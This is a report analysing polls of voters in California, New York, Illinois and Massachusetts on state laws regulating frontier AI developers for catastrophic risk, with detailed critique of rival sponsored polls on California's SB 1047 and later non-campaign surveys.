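# What voters in deep-blue states think about regulating technology companies and catastrophic AI risk

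## Which states, which laws and how an opinion poll on a bill works

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that an AI model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. Democrats govern all three states and Massachusetts, where pollsters have also asked voters about AI companies. Much of the evidence on what voters in these four states think comes from polls, and AI companies or groups campaigning for regulation paid for some of these polls.

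Do voters in heavily Democratic states want government to regulate large AI companies, and is the issue important enough to decide their vote? These questions need separate evidence, because a large majority can want a rule even if almost nobody bases their vote on it.

### Four deep-blue states

American election maps show Democratic states in blue and Republican states in red. Here, a deep-blue state is one that Democrats win by a wide margin and whose government they control. Both conditions matter. Vermont voted for Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by about 31 points in the 2024 presidential election but has a Republican governor. Control of government alone is an even less reliable guide after the November 2026 elections. A party has a "trifecta" when it holds the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature. Pantazi (2026), in *75% of Americans could have a Democratic governor*,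 counted 16 Democratic trifectas before election day and 22 afterwards, if candidates leading the following evening went on to win. Those 22 include Arizona and Wisconsin, which Trump won in 2024.

The four states pass both tests, some better than others. The votes below come from *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), except for New York's, which come from the American Presidency Project. New York lets several parties nominate the same candidate, and the Project adds together the votes each candidate received on different parties' ballot lines.

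| State | Harris, 2024 | Trump, 2024 | Harris's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 2,126,518 | 1,251,303 | 25.2 points |
| California | 9,276,179 | 6,081,697 | 20.1 points |
| New York | 4,619,195 | 3,578,899 | 12.6 points |
| Illinois | 3,062,863 | 2,449,079 | 10.9 points |

Illinois and New York are less Democratic than their reputation suggests. About 43% of voters in each chose Trump, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, won by only six points in 2022. In November 2026 she led by more than 20 points, and Democrats enlarged their majorities in both chambers (Wuthmann and Kim, 2026, *Four takeaways after Democrats’ big night in New York*). JB Pritzker became the first Democrat to win a third term as governor of Illinois (Kaufmann, 2026, *JB Pritzker wins historic third term as Illinois governor*). California elected Xavier Becerra to succeed Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat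 (Kuang, 2026, *It’s official*). Massachusetts already had a Democratic governor, and Republicans had taken no governorships from Democrats, with only Alaska and Kansas still uncalled (Pantazi).

Even in Massachusetts, Harris won only 61% of the vote, so if a sound poll of voters in one of these states finds 75% in favour of something, many of those supporters did not vote for Harris. Other states, including Maryland and Washington, would also qualify as deep-blue. This report covers these four because each has had a public argument over AI legislation and polls on it. That makes them a poor sample of Democratic states in general, and their voters may have heard more about the subject than most.

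### What the laws require, and what they leave to the courts

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a core set of requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). They cover frontier models, the most capable AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold. A large developer must publish a safety plan that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before releasing it. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, in Illinois within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. It may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The Illinois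 attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply.

Each law sets its own threshold for catastrophe. In Illinois, one test is the death or injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These laws cover a developer anywhere in the world if people in the state can use its model, so a legislative majority in Sacramento or Albany can set terms for firms with no office in the state. Congress could override these laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption.

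All of that is regulation, in which the state sets duties in advance, checks whether companies carry them out, and collects any fines. Under liability, someone who has been harmed, or their family, sues the company, and a court decides whether it owes them compensation. A developer could file every report on time and still lose such a case, or miss a reporting deadline and owe a fine without having hurt anyone.

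Some statutes give individuals a private right of action, which is the right to sue over a breach of the statute itself. Crowell & Moring note that these three laws give none, apart from their whistleblower provisions. People injured in a disaster involving an AI model would have to rely on ordinary injury law, for instance by arguing that the developer was negligent. A liability exemption would block those lawsuits, either entirely or only for developers that meet set conditions. A conditional exemption is also called a safe harbor.

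A poll question can easily blur the distinction between fines and lawsuits. A respondent who answers yes to "Should the state hold AI companies accountable?" may have either in mind. Someone might reasonably want injured people to be able to sue but doubt that state officials can judge a safety plan. So a majority that opposes a liability exemption does not necessarily support audits.

### Who answers a state poll

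Hardly anyone who answers a poll on an AI bill has read the bill. The pollster has perhaps two sentences to describe it, and the result depends on what those sentences say and who hears them.

A pollster first has to choose a population, the widest being all adults. Registered voters are the people on the voter roll, and likely voters are those the pollster expects to vote, usually based on their past turnout and what they say about the coming election. Each firm uses its own method to identify likely voters. The choice of population can move a result by several points. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) interviewed 1,707 adults in May 2026 for its *Californians and Their Government* (2026), fewer than 1,000 of whom were likely voters. Among all adults, 44% named the cost of living and the economy as the state's most important issue, compared with 37% of likely voters. All adults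 are the natural population for a question about what Californians want, but likely voters are better for assessing a legislator's electoral risk, and PPIC reports its election questions for likely voters only.

The pollster then has to reach people. Telephone pollsters call random numbers or numbers from the voter roll, and most people do not answer. Others text a link to a web questionnaire, which is cheaper but misses people who distrust links from strangers. Online panels are pools of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Some panels, including the Ipsos KnowledgePanel that PPIC used, recruit at random from lists of home addresses. Opt-in panels take volunteers, often for small rewards. They are quick and cheap, but each voter's chance of being in the sample is unknown, and the usual formulas for sampling error require it.

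### The margin of error, and what weighting does to it

The margin of error is the range within which a poll's result would fall 95 times in 100 if sampling chance were the only source of error. For a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far results would scatter if the pollster drew sample after sample from the same population. About 95% of those results would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

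If 1,000 respondents split evenly, p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. Pollsters normally quote this figure for the whole poll because an even split gives the largest margin. At 80% support, the margin is ±2.5 points. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

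Some groups answer polls more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose half of a state's voters have a college degree, but 800 of the 1,000 people who respond have one. Pollsters would count each graduate as 0.625 of a person and each non-graduate as 2.5. The weighted sample then matches the state on education, but half of the result depends on 200 people, so a few unusual answers among them can shift it noticeably.

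The design effect measures that loss. It is commonly approximated as the sample size times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Here the squared weights add up to 1,562.5 and the weights to 1,000, so the design effect is about 1.56. The margin of error grows by a factor of 1.25, the square root of the design effect, from ±3.1 to ±3.9. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 640.

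PPIC reports a margin of error of ±3.2 points for its 1,707 adults, including design effects. The formula for a purely random sample gives ±2.4. The design effect is therefore about 1.8, so a careful survey of 1,707 Californians is roughly as precise as a purely random sample of 940. Some pollsters report only that smaller margin, which makes their polls look more precise than others of the same size.

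Pollsters usually publish a topline, which gives the full questions and overall results, and sometimes crosstabs, which split those results by party, age and so on. The margin of error is larger for these smaller groups. The PPIC sample had about 366 Republicans, and with the same design effect, the margin for them alone is close to ±7 points. The margin is also larger for differences between polls. If two polls each have a margin of ±3.1 points, the margin on the difference between them is about ±4.4, so a three-point gap between two states could easily be chance.

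### How wording makes opinions on an unfamiliar bill

These calculations don't account for question wording, question order or timing, which PPIC warns can also affect results. These matter more for an AI bill than for an issue such as abortion, on which most people already had a view before the pollster called.

A bill might require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans, with fines of up to $10 million. A pollster could ask voters, "Do you support a bill to prevent AI from causing disasters?" This question describes only the bill's aim, which almost everyone shares. It omits whether safety plans would prevent disasters, what they would cost and who would enforce them. An opponent could skew the answers the other way by asking about "a bill to impose new restrictions on California's technology industry".

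A question such as "Do you agree that the state should require safety plans?" can overstate support, because some respondents agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them, especially when they have no opinion of their own. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The remedy is to offer a choice, such as requiring plans or leaving the matter to the companies.

The arguments respondents hear also affect their answers. In a message test, the pollster gives respondents chosen arguments to see how far they shift opinion. This is a legitimate way for a campaign to decide what to put in its advertisements, but the final figure describes people who have just heard one side's case. A balanced question gives both sides' arguments before asking for a view. However, balance depends partly on the judgment of the person writing the question, who can easily give one side a concrete danger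 and the other a vague worry about innovation.

Earlier questions in a poll can also sway answers, though less noticeably. Ten questions about deepfakes, job losses and children's chatbots will put a respondent in a different mood from ten about economic growth. A press release that gives only one percentage is therefore weak evidence unless the full questionnaire is available.

Leaving out a "don't know" option can also raise the support a poll records, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 60% of voters support the imaginary bill, 15% oppose it and 25% don't know. If the pollster drops the third option and the undecided split in the same proportion as everyone else, the poll shows 80% in favour, a rise of 20 points, and 20% against.

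A sponsored poll, paid for by an organization with an interest in the result, can have a fairly drawn sample and correct arithmetic. The sponsor's influence usually comes from choosing the questions and being free not to publish a disappointing result.

### Support, intensity and salience

Support is the share of poll respondents who favour a policy. Intensity is how strongly they favour it, which pollsters measure by offering "strongly" and "somewhat" as separate answers. Salience is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. For example, a voter can strongly favour seat-belt laws without ever having chosen a governor because of them.

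Salience is the hardest of these to measure. One method is to ask an open question, such as PPIC's about the most important issue facing the state, so that respondents have to think of the subject themselves. Another is to ask whether they would vote against a candidate who opposed AI regulation, but that question prompts them to think about AI, which they may not do when they vote.

Public support for a policy can differ widely from the votes it wins for a candidate. In a hypothetical electorate of 100,000, 80,000 people support a safety rule for AI companies and 20,000 oppose it. Only 1,000 people, or 1%, will choose a candidate based on the rule alone. Candidate A supports the rule, candidate B opposes it, and the other 99,000 voters split evenly between them for unrelated reasons.

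If the single-issue voters have the same opinions as everyone else, 800 of them vote for A and 200 for B. A wins by 600 votes, or 0.6 points, so the 80% majority would change the result only in a nearly tied race. But people who vote on an issue may have different views on it from the rest of the electorate. If 900 of the 1,000 oppose the rule, perhaps because their jobs depend on AI companies, B wins by 800 votes even though 80% of the electorate still supports the rule.

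The result also depends on the candidates disagreeing and on voters knowing that they do. If A and B both back the rule, the issue won't change how the 1,000 vote, however much they care about it. This is common in deep-blue states, because the Democratic primary often decides who holds office, and the candidates in it tend to agree about regulating large companies.

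## California 2024: rival polls on the SB 1047 safety bill

California's argument over catastrophic AI risk began in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered versions of these models that a company had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, if the fine-tuning took more than $10 million of computing power.

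Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation.

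The Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means that they worked with its author to get it passed. Elon Musk endorsed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI warned that businesses might flee the state, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, urged Newsom not to sign. Most of the politicians on both sides were Democrats, so Democratic voters could not rely much on party loyalty to choose a side.

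The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them. He argued that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, while a large model doing something harmless would face strict standards. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

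### The polls side by side

The bill's supporters polled first. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reported 77% support in May. The survey memo does not name its client, but Garrison Lovely, in The American Prospect that August, identified the client as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that openly uses polling to press lawmakers for regulation, next published two polls, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. The Chamber of Commerce then hired the polling firm Bold Decision. The resulting poll, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by 18 points.

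Three more polls appeared in September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) surveyed Latino Californians. YouGov interviewed voters for Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI wrote a question with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and published the answers in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

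| Sponsor | Pollster | Dates (2024) | Sample | Margin | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely voters, California | ±3.5 | 77% | not in memo |
| AIPI | AIPI, web panels | July 9 | 1,000 voters, California | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | AIPI, online | August 4–5 | 1,000 voters, California | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
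| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters, California | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
| Latino Community Foundation | BSP Research | released in September | 902 Latino voters, California | ±3.3 | 75% | not in release |
| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters, whole country | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI, with Dean Ball | AIPI, web panels | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters, California | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% |

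The figure for Latino voters comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). A third AIPI poll, which Lovely reported on August 28, put support at 70%.

Bold Decision began interviewing four days after AIPI finished its second poll, and found support 37 points lower. The margin of error on the difference between those two polls is about ±6 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The choice of population cannot explain it either, because AIPI also limited its September sample to likely voters, as Bold Decision did, and found 62% support. That leaves the questions, including those that respondents answered before the one about the bill.

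Among people who took a side, support for the bill was fairly steady across the AIPI polls, at 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% under the wording that Ball helped to write. Support among all respondents rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, but opposition rose by nearly as much, because the share who were not sure fell from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side in the other polls, Bold Decision found 38% support and YouGov found 87%.

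The next table compares how four of the pollsters described the bill.

| | David Binder Research, May | AIPI, July | Rosenblatt, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | "California companies" building the most powerful systems | companies that develop advanced AI | "small startup companies" | developers of large models |
| What they must do | test, then add safeguards | test and take precautions | carry out state orders | safety protocols, audits, certification |
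| New state body | not mentioned | not mentioned | mentioned first | mentioned |
| Enforcement | attorney general could hold them accountable | liability for catastrophic harm | fines of tens of millions of dollars | attorney general could sue |
| Case for the bill | examples of catastrophe within the description | given first | none | given last |
| Case against | none | given last | the only case given | given first |
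| Support | 77% | 59% | 28% | 62% |

### How supporters reached 77% and 80%

Respondents in the May poll heard that companies would have to test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if testing showed that a system could cause a catastrophe. This fairly summarizes the bill's central duty. The poll's examples are mostly fair too, since the bill names biological weapons, and an attack that shut down the power grid would count as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The poll's reference to "California companies" is wrong, because the bill applied to developers wherever they were based.

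The question did not mention that the bill would create a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology, require developers to certify their compliance to it, and let it charge them fees. All three provisions were in the California Legislature's text of April 8, a month before the interviews. The question also gave no reason to oppose the bill. These omissions are a problem because, as the question was worded, voters were choosing between testing for catastrophe and doing nothing.

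David Binder Research then gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions, and support rose to 82%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* presented this message test result as showing that 82% of California voters "support the core provisions of SB 1047", without mentioning that respondents had first answered a one-sided question and then read more from the same side.

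In September, YouGov polled for another of the bill's sponsors and found 78% support. It used nearly the same description of the bill, after an opening sentence saying that the bill could have "national impacts". The sample was national, as the sponsor's press release disclosed, and YouGov weighted it to represent registered voters by US census region, according to the toplines. The poll therefore does not show what Californians thought, and only Californians could vote for or against Newsom. The campaign page *Help spread the word!* reported the result as "80% of Americans support this common-sense regulation", in an appeal for videos urging Newsom to sign.

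That 80% comes from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and had no "not sure" option. AIPI had asked Californians almost the same question in July, but with a "not sure" option. The full results, in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), show 52% for signing, 14% for a veto and 34% not sure. Among those who chose a side, 79% favored signing and 21% favored a veto, almost the same as YouGov's result. The match is partly luck, since the samples and the preceding questions differed.

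### What AIPI left out

AIPI's July question was much better than the two above because it gave respondents arguments from both sides. They read that SB 1047 would make companies developing advanced AI conduct safety tests and would "create liability" if their models caused catastrophic harm and the companies had not taken appropriate precautions. They then read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by a longer list of opponents' arguments that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest.

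The poll question described the bill's testing provisions accurately, but the phrase "create liability" was less precise. Only the attorney general could sue for violations of the bill's safety duties, so the bill gave injured people no new right to sue. The phrase also understated how early the state could act. Before the August amendments, a developer could face civil penalties for breaking the rules even if nobody had been hurt, which Anthropic was lobbying to change. The question also left out the size threshold, though this omission probably helped opponents because it left the worry about small developers unanswered.

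Like the May question, AIPI's main question did not mention the new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The Chamber opened with it. AIPI asked about the agency separately, along with seven other parts of the bill, and it was the least popular of the eight. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the results shows 53% in favour, 13% against and 34% not sure. Safety measures had 74% support, emergency shutdown 73% and liability for catastrophic harm 70%.

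The opposing case was also weaker because people who disagreed with it had written it. AIPI's version has opponents accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which makes them sound short of arguments. When AIPI asked which side's arguments respondents agreed with more, 16% chose the opponents in both July and August. In September, when Ball had helped to write the arguments, 28% did. The samples differ, but a 12-point gap is well outside their combined margin of error. Perhaps some respondents who had seemed to support the bill, or to have no view, had not yet heard a good argument against it.

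AIPI's July press release said that 73% wanted companies to test large models for catastrophic capabilities, but its own toplines give 67%; 73% was the result for the question on emergency shutdown. The release also emphasized that 64% of tech workers supported the bill. The crosstabs, again from the Future of Life Institute, put support among everyone else at 58%. Comparing group results with the overall ones suggests that tech workers made up about a tenth of the sample, or 100 people. With this poll's design effect of about 2.8, the margin of error for a group that size is roughly ±16 points. The poll therefore cannot support the statement, made by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener after the veto, that tech workers were "even more likely" than the general public to support the bill.

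A different problem with the August poll is that the bill changed soon afterwards. AIPI asked about amendments that Anthropic had proposed, and respondents rejected them. Some 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred and 17% agreed that companies should be liable only afterwards. Ten days after the interviews ended, an Assembly committee removed the Division. The final text also limited the largest penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Yet the joint poll in September found almost the same support for the amended bill as AIPI had found for the original. This suggests that respondents were judging the general idea of a safety law for powerful AI and did not have very strong views on individual provisions.

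### Testing the Chamber's question

The Chamber got the headline result into Politico's California newsletter before Bold Decision published its questions in the order they were asked. Respondents first said how much they had heard about AI and whether they viewed it positively. They then read that California had long led the world in technology and that, by experts' estimates, AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had about 18 million jobs at the time. Immediately before the question on SB 1047, 80% said it was very or somewhat important for the state to lead the AI industry.

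The first sentence of Bold Decision's question said the bill would set up a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". This had some basis, because during the interviews the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed to place under a Board of Frontier Models. The April text also required some developers to follow the Division's guidance. But developers wrote their own safety plans, while the question's wording suggests an official approving designs. After the amendments, a nine-member board remained, mainly to approve regulations on matters such as which models were large enough to be covered.

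The second sentence is much worse. It says that "small startup companies" might have to pay fines of tens of millions of dollars. The final bill covered a new model only if its training cost at least $100 million. At that threshold, the maximum penalty was 10% of the training cost, or $10 million, for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, so fines of that size were possible. But a company that can spend $100 million on computing power for a single model is not a small startup in any ordinary sense. According to The American Prospect, the estimated training costs of all known models were still below $100 million when the Assembly voted.

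The Chamber's best defence is the fine-tuning rule. A startup could spend $10 million adapting someone else's model, and the final bill would have covered it. If the penalty depended on that $10 million alone, the maximum would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It could reach tens of millions only if a court also counted the original developer's spending, and the bill's wording leaves that unclear.

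In the poll's wording, these fines apply "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats". The final bill had no such mechanism. Its large penalties required a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and the attorney general would have had to win in court. Earlier versions penalized more kinds of violation, but also through a civil case.

In the last sentence, "some say" that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Opponents did argue this, so a pollster may reasonably include it, but no supporter's argument accompanies it. Respondents could finish the question without learning that the bill had anything to do with safety, and were then asked for their view "given everything you just read".

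Denise Davis of the Chamber told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener replied that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", and called it a push poll question. A push poll, strictly defined, is a campaign tactic in which callers pretend to run a survey in order to spread a damaging claim to large numbers of voters. Bold Decision interviewed a normal sample and published the answers, so its poll was a message test for one side, and it is informative as one. After a warning about jobs and no case in favour, 46% of likely voters opposed the bill, 26% were neutral and 28% still supported it. Only 21% were strongly opposed. This is a mixed result for an opposition campaign deciding whether it could turn the public against the bill.

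### The question a critic helped to write

AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, and Ball agreed on the September wording after critics had complained about earlier polls. It begins with the bill's official title, which includes the words "Safe and Secure". It then lists safety protocols, audits and certification of compliance, all of which are in the final text, and accurately describes the attorney general's power to bring civil actions. The phrase "A new state board to regulate these AI models" overstates the board's role, which would if anything reduce support for the bill. The question omits the size of the penalties, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

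This time the question began with opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify), which they consider essential to competition and safety research. It then gave supporters' argument, which cited cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%).

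This poll is the best evidence on the bill, mainly because Colson and Ball could each object to wording that helped the other. Colson wanted to find high support, and Ball had no interest in helping him do so. They also tested the bill in its final form on likely California voters. The published margin of error is wider than the simple formula gives, which suggests that it allows for weighting.

It is not beyond criticism. AIPI conducted the interviews in English only, and supporters had the last word. Ball's argument about open-source AI is one that a specialist would make. The fear of losing jobs and companies, which the Chamber had used and most voters would grasp at once, is missing from the main question. The same poll shows that fuller opposing arguments narrow the lead:

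- On the bill itself, 62% were in favour and 25% against.
- On a longer set of arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents.
- With well-known backers and critics named, and a warning about startups added, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents.

These are different questions, so the decline does not show that anyone changed their mind. Between the second and third questions, agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans (46% and 47%). The named critics included Pelosi and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, while the supporters included Musk. Some Democrats may well have followed politicians they trusted, which would matter in a state where a Democratic governor makes the decision. This is a guess, because the questions also presented different arguments.

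Respondents had to read roughly 150 words before answering. Voters who had never heard of SB 1047, surely most of them, had no opinion of it until then, so for them the poll measures opinion right after a short and fairly even briefing, not what they thought the day before or would have thought after a month of advertising. None of the questions AIPI published in July, and none of the Chamber's, covered whether respondents had heard of the bill, though the Chamber did find that 87% had heard a lot or some about AI in general.

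Opinions on the bill appear to have been soft. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported it, but only 47% thought their state legislators should vote for it. The share who were not sure rose from 22% on the first question to 38% on the second, even though respondents had by then read arguments on both sides and answered nine more questions.

The effect on votes is weaker still. In July, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for their representative if that person supported SB 1047, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. The Latino Community Foundation found a much larger effect in September, when eight in ten Latino voters said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supports regulating AI "to ensure it is safe, secure, and trustworthy". That wording probably raised the number, since few people would object to making AI safe. AIPI conceded in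 its release that AI was less salient than other political topics.

### Should Washington or Sacramento act?

The Chamber's other headline finding was that Californians wanted the federal government to set AI policy. Asked whether "policies for the safe and responsible development of AI" were best addressed at a federal or a state level, 51% of respondents chose federal, 25% chose state and 24% didn't know. The question itself was worded fairly, but respondents had just read about state bureaucrats fining startups, which probably made them less likely to choose the state.

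But the Chamber's question was about what voters would ideally want. Congress had passed no comparable law, so in 2024 Newsom was choosing between a state law and none. When AIPI and Ball asked voters in September what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% thought that only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. The two results are compatible, because a voter can prefer a national law and still want a state law until one exists. Wiener took that position himself. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported that he would support a strong federal law that preempted California's, so he could reasonably have answered "federal" to the Chamber's question.

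AIPI worded its own July question less carefully. Respondents chose between California leading on regulation, because it is a center of innovation, and avoiding "harsh regulations" that might drive companies away. The federal government was not an option, so the 57% to 16% result does not measure views on its role.

### What an experiment could add

Comparing the AIPI and Chamber polls suggests that wording and question order moved support by about 35 points, but the polls differed in too many other ways to tell which part of the wording caused the shift. It may have been the mention of fines, the lack of an argument for safety, or the mention of 11 million jobs.

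A randomised experiment can separate these. The pollster randomly splits one sample in half and gives each half a different version of the question, so that nothing else differs systematically between the halves. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about ±6 points before weighting. A gap as large as the one between the AIPI and Chamber polls would be clear, but the effect of swapping the order of two arguments might be too small to detect. Each SB 1047 poll sponsor reported a single wording of its main question. This is understandable, because a campaign gains little from showing how much its result depends on phrasing.

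The academic study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a related method, the conjoint experiment, to AI policy. Respondents compare two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, choose the one they prefer and say how strongly they support each. Three features vary at random: whether the purpose is to protect people from AI harms or to promote technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules apply nationally or internationally. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one matters on its own. For instance, if proposals aimed at safety won 60% of their contests with proposals aimed at innovation, the effect of purpose would be 20 points (60% minus 40%).

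The two sides' questions about SB 1047 also differed in whether they emphasized safety or innovation. But respondents in the conjoint experiment compare different regulations, while Californians polled in 2024 read different descriptions of the same bill. A voter who ranks safety well above innovation might still have opposed the bill in the Chamber's poll, because the question contained no indication that the bill was about safety.

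## California after the veto: surveys not tied to a campaign

In late September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It includes the core requirements that California shares with New York and Illinois, but not the yearly outside audit that SB 1047 would have required.

Between April 2025 and July 2026, several organizations surveyed Californians about AI without asking them to back or reject a bill. These surveys are a useful check on the SB 1047 polls because no sponsor needed a particular answer before a vote or a governor's decision. Some sponsors still had an interest in AI policy, and one advocacy group used its survey partly to find which arguments would win support.

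### Broad support for safety tests

The most detailed survey comes from Carnegie California, the West Coast program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,601 adults, with a margin of error of ±3.4 points. YouGov interviewed them in English and Spanish between June 27 and July 24, 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization set up by eBay's founder, supported the work with a grant. The researchers consulted officials, academics, companies and advocacy groups but chose the questions themselves.

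In the Carnegie survey, 77% of respondents agreed that government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they will prevent harm, including 57% who agreed strongly. By coincidence, the same share backed SB 1047 in its sponsors' first poll, which described the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. The Carnegie statement mentioned neither a bill nor a catastrophe, so the campaign's wording cannot be the only reason majorities favoured testing.

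However, the Carnegie researchers asked people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to overstate support. In the same survey, 72% agreed that organizations investing in AI tools should help set guidelines for their safe use, and 67% that making AI safe needs a nationwide effort by government, industry, universities and civil society. Respondents could consistently agree with all three statements without making the choice legislators faced between a binding law and the industry's own guidelines.

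Support for protecting whistleblowers was similar, at 79%, with 8% opposed. The parties barely differed (86% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans were in favour), although Democrats were more likely to be strongly in favour (71% to 56%). Support was much higher among registered voters (83%) than among people who had not registered (60%). The question was about employees of technology companies who speak out about illegal uses of AI. SB 53 also protects people who warn of a catastrophic risk, which might not involve any lawbreaking, but the question did not cover them.

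53% of Californians strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3% strongly disagreed. The parties did differ on this question, with 60% of Democrats strongly agreeing compared with 46% of Republicans. Older people were also more likely to strongly agree, at 63% of those aged 65 and over compared with around half of everyone younger. But 70% of Californians also said that AI was important to the country's economic growth and competitiveness, and 66% said it was important to the state's. Many voters therefore believe both that the industry is valuable and that it is dangerous, which helps to explain how two campaigns could get opposite results in 2024. The Chamber of Commerce opened with the industry's value to California, while the bill's supporters opened with the industry's dangers.

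CalCompute, a publicly run computing cluster for AI research that both SB 1047 and SB 53 provided for, was much less popular. Only 45% supported it, even though Klaus and colleagues described its purpose favourably, as making AI safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. A majority of Democrats (56%) were in favour, while more Republicans opposed it (42%) than supported it. Californians may like rules for AI companies much more than public spending on AI.

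### A choice between laws and trusting companies

Making respondents choose is a better way to test support for regulation. *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) is a study by TechEquity, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for the technology industry. The MacArthur Foundation supported the study, and the research firm Diffusion ran it with Lake Research Partners and Voss Strategy. They surveyed 1,400 adults from an online panel between April 29 and May 8, 2025. The core sample was 1,000 people, and the other 400 were extra Black, Asian American and "tech-savvy" respondents, whom the researchers then weighted. The published margin of ±3.1 points matches the simple formula for 1,000 people, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

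In Diffusion's longer report, *California AI Compass*, 70% said that voluntary guidelines were not enough and that strong laws should force companies to make AI safe and secure. Only 18% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference. This is stronger evidence than the Carnegie figure because respondents had a real alternative. The choice was also a current policy issue. *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), a Politico article, reported that OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept voluntary safety commitments in place of binding state laws.

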